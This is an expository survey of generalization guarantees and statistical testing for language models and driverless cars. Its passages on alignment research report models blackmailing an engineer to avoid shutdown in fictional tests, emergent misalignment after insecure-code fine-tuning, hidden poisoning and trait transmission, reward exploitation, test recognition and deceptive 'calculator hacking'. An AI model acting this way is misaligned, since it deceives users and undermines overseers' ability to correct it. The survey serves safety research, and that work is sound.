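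Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of human comparisons can support. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy may use M comparisons and move at most K nats of KL divergence from the original. Its average gain in true quality is then at most

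σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K applies even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws is only about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above average.

With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at about 13 nats. Moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit on the gain, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 16%. The assumption of independent qualities is pessimistic, because a real reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. Even so, the predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, who used a reward model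 with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. These experiments did not test whether human judgments follow the same curve.

Other work shows that a reward model's average error is an incomplete measure of how well it will train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Part of the reason may be which answers developers use to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark results can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy produces. Errors also aren't always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some do no harm or even speed up learning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for very strong optimization,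 where the extremes matter most. In these results, more optimization keeps helping as long as extreme true quality is more common than extreme errors. When extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimization can lower true quality.

### How alignment training generalizes

Developers also train models directly to behave well, and the choice of training examples strongly affects where the good behavior appears. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this at Anthropic, after earlier tests in which Claude and other companies' models sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The paper concluded that Claude behaved badly largely because nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behavior had consisted of ordinary chat, without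 the tools that a model uses when it acts on its own.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, all with responses that avoided the bad action. The rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits of the model's behavior, so it mainly made the test worse at detecting misalignment.

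In another dataset, users rather than the AI faced ethical dilemmas, and the model gave them careful advice. Three million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, also carried over to different situations. Together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

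A generalization bound could have correctly guaranteed that the model trained on test-like cases would behave well in new dilemmas of the same kind, but it would not have predicted the model's audit results. No existing theorem explains why the advice data worked better, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full explanation. The audits also cover a limited set of situations, so a model that does well in them may still behave badly elsewhere.

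A model's earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. A theorem that treats the alignment data as the sample and measures success by the loss on that data could not distinguish between the two models.

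### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's behavior on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained unrequested security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or statements that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. The original model never did so. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

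The same training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, did not have it either. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself. Fine-tuning a model that had only been pretrained had a similar effect, so earlier alignment training is not the cause.

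This fine-tuning succeeded by the standards of learning theory, because GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks from the distribution that supplied its examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs even when fine-tuning can change the model only through a single rank-1 adapter. Such a small update has a short description, so a compression bound might be tight, but it would cover only programming tasks.

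Mixing good data into fine-tuning can hide misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on combinations of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. But a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when formatting instructions made the same questions resemble the programming data. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the examples. If prompts that resemble the programming data made up 1% of a model's use, a 22% rate on them would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate of misaligned answers.

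Researchers disagree about why training on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes one account, in which a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and reaches a lower training loss than one confined to the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong case of one, which is consistent with that account. They also found that the misalignment varied across questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the kind of misalignment depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

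*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found the phenomenon without deliberately harmful examples. It appeared after models learned to exploit flaws in their rewards, including in a developer's actual training process, and after reinforcement learning with rewards that had no harmful content.

### Chosen prompts and inserted data

The theorems assume that nobody selects the examples with the model's weaknesses in mind. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a guarantee that it rarely fails on random prompts is correct. But someone who wants the model to fail can search for a prompt that works and use it every time, and others can copy it. The average failure rate then gives no useful limit on how often this person succeeds.

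An adversary may also insert examples into the training data. Suppose these are 0.1% of the data and the trained model's average loss on the combined distribution is 1%. Its average loss on the legitimate part is then at most 1%/0.999, or about 1.001%, so a guarantee for ordinary inputs hardly changes. But the inserted examples may be nearly all the evidence about some rare kind of input, and can then determine how the model responds to it. The 5% result of Dubiński and colleagues shows how a small share of the data can have an effect that standard tests miss, although the researchers chose that data themselves.

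Inspecting the data may not be enough to prevent one model from passing misalignment to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained numbers with negative associations. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer who trains one model on another's output therefore can't assume that examples are harmless just because they look harmless.

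Independence can fail without any adversary. People copy popular prompts from each other, and a company's software may send a million requests that begin with the same instructions. If the model mishandles those instructions, it may fail on all of the requests, whereas independent errors would be spread over many users.

### Actions that change later inputs

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, partly creates its own inputs, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one message does not usually change the next message. If a programming agent deletes a file that other programs need, its next inputs are error messages from a broken system. Careful human programmers rarely break a system this way, so examples of their work may contain little about how to repair one.

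Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, as long as its situation resembles the training data. If each mistake affected only one step, a task of 100 steps would contain 0.1 bad steps on average. If every step after the first mistake were also bad, the average would be about 5, or 50 times as many. As with the errors in long answers discussed earlier, the increase depends on whether the model can recover. Some of an agent's mistakes are harder to undo than a wrong sentence, because a sent payment or a deleted database may be unrecoverable.

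An agent's actions affect its later inputs, so the distribution of inputs depends on the agent. Low error on steps recorded from people or an earlier agent applies only to the situations they reached. One repair is to count a whole task as one example and let the agent carry it out in an environment that responds to its actions. If the tasks and environments are i.i.d., the usual bounds apply to the result of the whole task. But this gives far fewer examples for the same amount of computation, and a simulated environment may respond differently from the real one.

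The same dependence appears during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in RLHF the policy samples answers from its own current distribution and learns from their scores, so each update changes the data for the next one. This dependence can even affect systems that take no actions themselves. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. If clinics used the network to help make that judgment, they could not expect the marks to be there.

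Greater skill can make an agent with a wrong objective more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed objective, defined by outcomes, in a complex environment. It proves that, under certain conditions, simple or random behavior is safe but sufficiently capable pursuit of the objective leads to catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem shows that evidence from weak agents, which never reach the dangerous outcomes, may be a poor guide to strong ones, but it does not establish that any current agent meets the conditions.

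### Guarantees that assume less

Theorists have weakened several of these assumptions, but each weaker assumption has drawbacks. Robust learning replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions around it. For example, if no case is more than ten times as common in use as in training, an error rate of 0.1% in training conditions can rise to at most 1% in use. For a general loss, the worst possible average in use is the average over the worst tenth of training cases, and a training method can minimize that figure directly. Only a tenth of the examples determine this average, so estimating it takes roughly ten times as much data. A model trained to minimize it also usually does somewhat worse on ordinary cases. Someone must still justify the factor of ten, and no finite factor covers a kind of input that never occurs in training.

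The goal of multi-distribution learning is to train one model that does well on each of several listed distributions, such as different languages or groups of users. For a finite class of M models and k distributions, the union bound shows that (ln M + ln(k/δ)) / (2ε²) examples from each distribution are enough to keep every generalization gap below ε. The total is about k times the number needed for one distribution, although sampling more from the distributions where the current model does worst can reduce it. The guarantee doesn't cover groups missing from the list, and if the listed groups need different answers to the same input, even the best single model may serve all of them badly.

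Both Ben-David and colleagues and *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* describe how a developer with a few labeled examples from the target can combine them with plentiful source data. Training gives weight α to target errors and 1 − α to source errors. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (divergence + λ). If the divergence and λ total 0.3, setting α to 0.9 limits the difference to 0.03. But most of the weight then falls on the few target examples, so chance affects the result more.

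Online learning does not assume that inputs come from any distribution, as in the earlier result on reasoning chains with adversarial prompts. The learner sees the correct answer after each prediction and adjusts. With M candidate models and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard method that picks candidates at random, favoring those with good records, has an expected total loss over T rounds of at most √(T ln M / 2) more than the best single candidate. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 186 extra mistakes in expectation, or 1.9 percentage points. The learner needs a reliable correct answer after every round, which users of a deployed language model seldom supply, and if every candidate is bad, the learner can be just as bad and still satisfy the bound. The comparison is also much less meaningful for an agent, because every candidate is evaluated on the inputs that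 the learner met, whereas a different candidate would have acted differently and met other inputs.

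## Statistical tests of deployed systems

A developer with a finished model can test it on new cases from the setting where it is used, rather than relying on a theorem about training. The resulting bounds on its error depend on their own assumptions.

### A fixed model and a fresh test

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 new questions i.i.d. from those that users ask, has the model answer each one once, and finds that 80% of the answers are right. The single-model version of Hoeffding's inequality applies, and at δ = 0.05 its margin is

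√( ln 20 / 2n ) = √( 3.0 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.012.

With 95% confidence, then, the true accuracy is at most 1.2 points below the measured one, so it is at least 78.8%.

The complexity term accounts for the training method's freedom to pick a model after seeing the examples. It vanishes here because the model is fixed before the test questions are chosen, so the proof needs no union bound.

Zhu and colleagues also applied their bound for fresh prompts, which rests on the same argument, to other domains. They tested each of their four compressed models on the three domains it was not trained on, and all twelve guarantees were non-vacuous. A model trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's measured accuracy. A model trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's. The bound requires checkable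 answers from the new domain, so it can't predict a model's accuracy in an untested domain.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, it gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the error rate, while an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 1.2%.

### What spoils a test

A benchmark that has been public for years may be in the model's training data, in which case the model is not independent of the questions. Suppose a model has memorized a fifth of the test, and it gets 95% of those questions right and 70% of the others. It scores 75%, five points above its accuracy on new questions. That gap is four times the statistical allowance. Adding more questions from the same source doesn't reduce the error, because it isn't due to chance.

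Repeated use of one test set causes a similar problem. If a developer keeps the best of 1,000 models, the union bound corrects for the choice with a modestly wider margin of error, but only if the developer fixed all the models in advance. Using earlier scores to design the next model can bias the results much more. For example, suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips. A developer submits 1,000 random answer sheets, learns only the total score of each, reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined sheet scores about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other such test. The correction for 1,000 candidates doesn't cover the combined sheet, because the developer used the scores to select it from a vastly larger number of possible sheets.

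Questions also come in clusters. If a reading test has 1,000 passages with ten questions each, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten wrong. The safe approach is to treat each passage's average score as one example. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1,000 then gives an allowance of 3.9 points, however strongly the answers within a passage depend on each other.

### No failures in n trials

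For serious failures, the usual test result is that none occurred. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. Any p above 3/n would therefore have produced a failure at least 95% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on p is about

3/n.

By the rule of three, a system with no failures in n independent trials has a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on its failure rate. To support a claim that a system fails at most once in a million trials, a developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then requires about 4.7 million trials in total. If the grader detects only half of all failures, a test with no detected failures gives a limit of about 6/n.

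A failure that occurs once in a million messages can still happen often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, three million trials without a failure would be compatible with 2,500 failures a day. Showing that fewer than one failure a day is likely would take 7.5 billion such trials, equal to three days of actual use.

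### Testing on past conversations

These limits apply to the distribution that supplied the test cases, so the test cases should be realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took theirs from real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

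Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, 21 times as many. A confidence limit on sampling error would not have revealed the problem, because the main cause was a difference between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of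 about 2.5.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were much closer to the rate for real ones. Simulation reduces this source of bias, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

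### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure's probability with fewer trials than sampling directly from the model. The tester samples from an altered distribution in which the failure is common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes a certain bad answer 1,000 times as probable, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low if the altered distribution rarely produces the failures that account for most of the probability.

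Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare failures in transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined a "failure" as the model's top prediction being a particular token. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on more than four billion random inputs from each distribution, while each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

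Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and extended it into the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it requires finding inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

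This ranking depended partly on how the estimates were scored. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, and many estimates were. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

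They also tried a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten simulated patterns of activity passes at each of nine successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 10^(−9). This method was the best or nearly the best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may be acceptable in a safety test. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs, and a developer could block any harmful token.

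Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 whole answers to each of 313 harmful requests, using models with one to about fourteen billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Importance sampling from a less safe version of the same model matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm.

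The estimates also showed that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700 in the worst of 25 rewordings. Millions of trials of a single wording without a harmful answer would therefore be poor evidence of how the model responds to users who word the request differently.

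Weighted ensemble sampling does not require an altered model. It starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total weight, and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem likely to fail. The program makes copies so that 500 of the next 1,000 come from this group, and divides the group's 1% of the weight among them. Each failure among these copies then adds 0.00002 to the estimated probability of failure, instead of 0.001. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups. Poor grouping makes it less precise, because most runs may then find no failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, another 2026 framework, describes the field as still in its infancy.

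### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may also want to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than anyone has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that uses extreme value theory. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

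1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This can be far below 1% and still be measurable.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest p.
3. Fit a straight line to −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10^(−8) and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10^(−6), so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have p of about 10^(−4.5), and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400.

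Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

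These experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts came from the same distribution as the later prompts. Unlike the rule of three, the method gives no confidence limit. It assumes the line continues beyond the data, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would change the distribution. Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to their own estimates. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted the chance of meeting a very risky request among the other 70%.

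### Conformal prediction

The tests described so far measure how often a system fails. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s onward, changes the system's output to keep its error rate below a chosen level. For a model that answers multiple-choice questions, for example, a user could choose a permitted error rate of α.

1. Define a score for every possible answer, such as one minus the probability that the model gives it. A high score means a poor fit.
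2. Collect n new questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and compute the score of each correct answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The returned set then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. Adding the score of the new question's correct answer makes 1,000 scores. If the new question is like the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%.

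The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable. I.i.d. questions satisfy it, and so do questions drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. The model can be arbitrarily complicated or bad, since a bad model returns larger answer sets. A set that lists all four options is useless, even though it always contains the correct answer.

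The 90% coverage, meaning the share of new questions for which the prediction set contains the right answer, is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration questions, about one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 88.4%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

Second, coverage is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and have 95% coverage, while the rest are hard and have 45% coverage. Average coverage is 90%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a set without the right answer 55% of the time. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. However, a developer can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as medical and legal questions, if each group has enough labeled examples.

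### Removing claims from generated text

Open-ended questions have too many possible answers to list, so in 2023 Victor Quach and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to sample answers until a calibrated stopping rule is met. The resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability, but the user still has to identify it.

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed deleting doubtful claims from a single answer instead. A program splits the answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For every calibration answer, people check the claims, and the developer records the highest score among the false ones. The developer sorts these scores to set a threshold as before. In a new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. This removes all the false claims if the highest score among them is at or below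 the threshold, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80–90% on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original text.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much text the filter deletes, so an answer with every claim deleted satisfies it. It also holds only on average over topics, and John Cherian and colleagues objected in 2024 that the filter may be less reliable on some topics than on others. They also objected that an imperfect confidence score makes the filter delete many true claims. Their version lets the guaranteed level vary between answers, so the program can keep more of a difficult answer and report a lower probability that it is correct.

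Exchangeability is doubtful for a service in continuous use. In the OpenAI data, the typical variation in misbehavior rates during one model's life was larger than the typical change between successive models. Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the system's instructions explain some of this. A threshold calibrated in one month could have the wrong error rate in the next, although the study did not test conformal prediction. In the example with easy and hard questions, coverage falls from 90% to 70% if the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50%. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2021 how to keep the long-run error rate near its target even without exchangeability, by adjusting the threshold after each error, but this requires feedback after each answer on whether it was right.

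### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced some of the largest records of AI performance in actual use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analyzed more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The comparison counts injuries directly and does not depend on a theory of how the cars' neural networks learned to drive.

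Even this record is short for measuring the rarest outcomes, such as deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the rule of three, 270 million miles without a death would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely enough to show that the cars are no worse than average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles. A developer who wanted a strict limit for the current version would also have to restart the count after each substantial change to the software.

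The 82% figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on how well the human comparison matches the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. It is also an average over those conditions, some of which are rare. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones, calling their freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the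 year. The cars continued to drive on city streets.

The ban and the safety record are compatible. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Even if they had caused some, the average might have barely changed. If freeway construction zones made up 0.01% of all miles and the cars had ten times the average human rate of injury crashes there, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%.

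To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with construction zones, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake. Miles driven elsewhere, however many, could not replace these encounters.

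## What a conditional guarantee contributes to a case for reliability

Whether we rely on theorems about training or on tests of the finished system, we use observed cases to draw conclusions about unseen ones. David Hume argued in the 18th century that observations never logically imply such conclusions, and that justifying this kind of reasoning by its past success is circular. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. It affects any guarantee for a deployed model, usually through the guarantee's assumptions.

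### Learning theory and the problem of induction

Some philosophers hold that people justify a method of reasoning by adjusting it and their other beliefs until they all fit together. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, object that the results are fragile and unreliable. They would judge a method by how likely it is to reach correct conclusions, which statistical learning theory calculates.

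The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Strevens, a philosopher of science, points out that this already assumes a kind of uniformity in nature, and that a version of Hume's problem remains even if we grant the assumption. The remaining problem is how to choose the hypothesis class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, conclude that no learning method creates knowledge from scratch.

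A strength of the theory is that a generalization bound holds even if the class of rules contains no good one. In that case, the training error or the complexity term will usually be large, so the developer will get a limit on error that is too high to be useful instead of false reassurance.

The guarantee covers only prediction. In their review of Harman and Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate, but it would fail if a government made everyone wash their clothes more often. The policy would change the distribution of stains without preventing cancer, and the bound applies only to the old distribution.

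### Why learning methods are not all equal

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every method that learns from data alone fails on some problem where another method would succeed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and that we can compare methods given the same class. Suppose a class contains 1,000 classifiers and the training set contains 10,000 examples. A method that picks the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected error within 1.9 percentage points of the best in the class. By the same proof, a method that picks the classifier with the highest training error has an expected error within 1.9 points of the worst. Doubting that the class is any good is no reason to think the two methods are equally justified.

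The class itself still needs a justification. Hume supposed that all induction depends on one principle, that nature is uniform, so any argument from evidence for that principle would be circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference needs some assumption, but inferences need not all share the same one. If each inference has its own local assumption, the justification is no longer circular, but it may never end, because the evidence for each assumption relies on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have solved this. They prefer the local view partly because it is closer to how people investigate things. For example, the engineers behind a spam filter ask whether spammers will change tactics next month.

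### Does learning theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, derives a limited version of the advice to prefer simplicity. A class of models with a lower VC dimension has a stronger guarantee, so anyone who wants a guarantee has a reason to express their prior knowledge in as simple a class as they can. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple. It applies to classes rather than individual models, and simple models can form a complex class. For example, sine waves that differ only in frequency need just one parameter, yet they form a class of infinite VC dimension. Prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity, since otherwise the best choice would be a class with a single model, which leaves nothing to learn.

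In a sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to methods that trade some fit to the data for simplicity. These methods rank classes of models by simplicity, and the guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the ranking before seeing the data. Otherwise, the analyst could build a complicated model that fits the data perfectly, put it in a class of its own, and call that class simple.

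A better bound is a reason to prefer a simpler model only for someone who wants the guarantee. The compressible version of GPT-2 small had a much better bound than the ordinary version but was a much worse language model.

### From the method to the trained model

Sterkenburg cautions that a guarantee describes a learning method before it receives its data and does not give the probability that one particular trained model has a low error. Suppose 1,000 teams train classifiers on labels that are really coin flips, so every classifier's true error is 50%. Each team computes a valid 99% upper limit on its classifier's error. On average, up to ten teams will get a limit below 50%, which is wrong. A reader who hears only from those teams will always be misled, even though every team used a method that gives a correct limit 99% of the time.

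Drawing a conclusion about the trained model takes a further step, and Sterkenburg mentions two that statisticians use. The first, following Ronald Fisher, is to say that either the limit is correct or something improbable has happened. The second, following Jerzy Neyman, is to act on every 99% limit, because at most 1% of them will be wrong in the long run. Neyman's argument fails for someone who acts only on the limits that look good.

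### Can anyone check the assumptions?

A skeptic may object that a theorem only replaces doubt about its conclusion with doubt about its assumptions. Defenders reply that explicit assumptions are easier to check, but this is true of only some assumptions in the theorems for generative models.

| Assumption | Where it matters | How far a developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst fixed the code or prior before seeing the data | Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds | Mostly, with dated records and a search for test questions in the pretraining data |
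| Cases in use come from the same distribution as the sample | Nearly all the bounds | Partly, for past and present cases |
| The data have a smooth density with a positive lower limit | Error rates for diffusion models | Hardly at all in thousands of dimensions |
| Training finds the lowest possible loss | Error rates for neural networks | Hardly at all, since the lowest possible loss is unknown |
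| All unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Lower bounds on false statements | Easily for some subjects, and it is clearly false for arithmetic |

The second assumption matters most when deciding whether to rely on the model. A company can compare this month's prompts with those it used for testing, but it can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet. This is the problem of induction, and no theorem removes it. Someone who says only that a model "did well in testing" relies on the same assumption without stating it. Stating it is still useful, because the company then knows what to monitor and when to withdraw the guarantee.

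### Average behavior and worst cases

Explaining why a model generalizes is different from giving assurance that it will work. Sterkenburg observes that practitioners mostly justify a trained classifier by its performance on separate test data, not by the properties of the algorithm that produced it. Such a test can give good assurance without explaining why the classifier generalizes.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, mainly sets out a program for explaining deep learning. It calls the hoped-for theory "learning mechanics" and models it on physics, where a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure, can be predictable even when the motion of each molecule is not. Statisticians now often attribute deep learning's success to a bias toward simple functions. The paper treats this explanation as probably right but incomplete, because only a study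 of training can show where the bias comes from.

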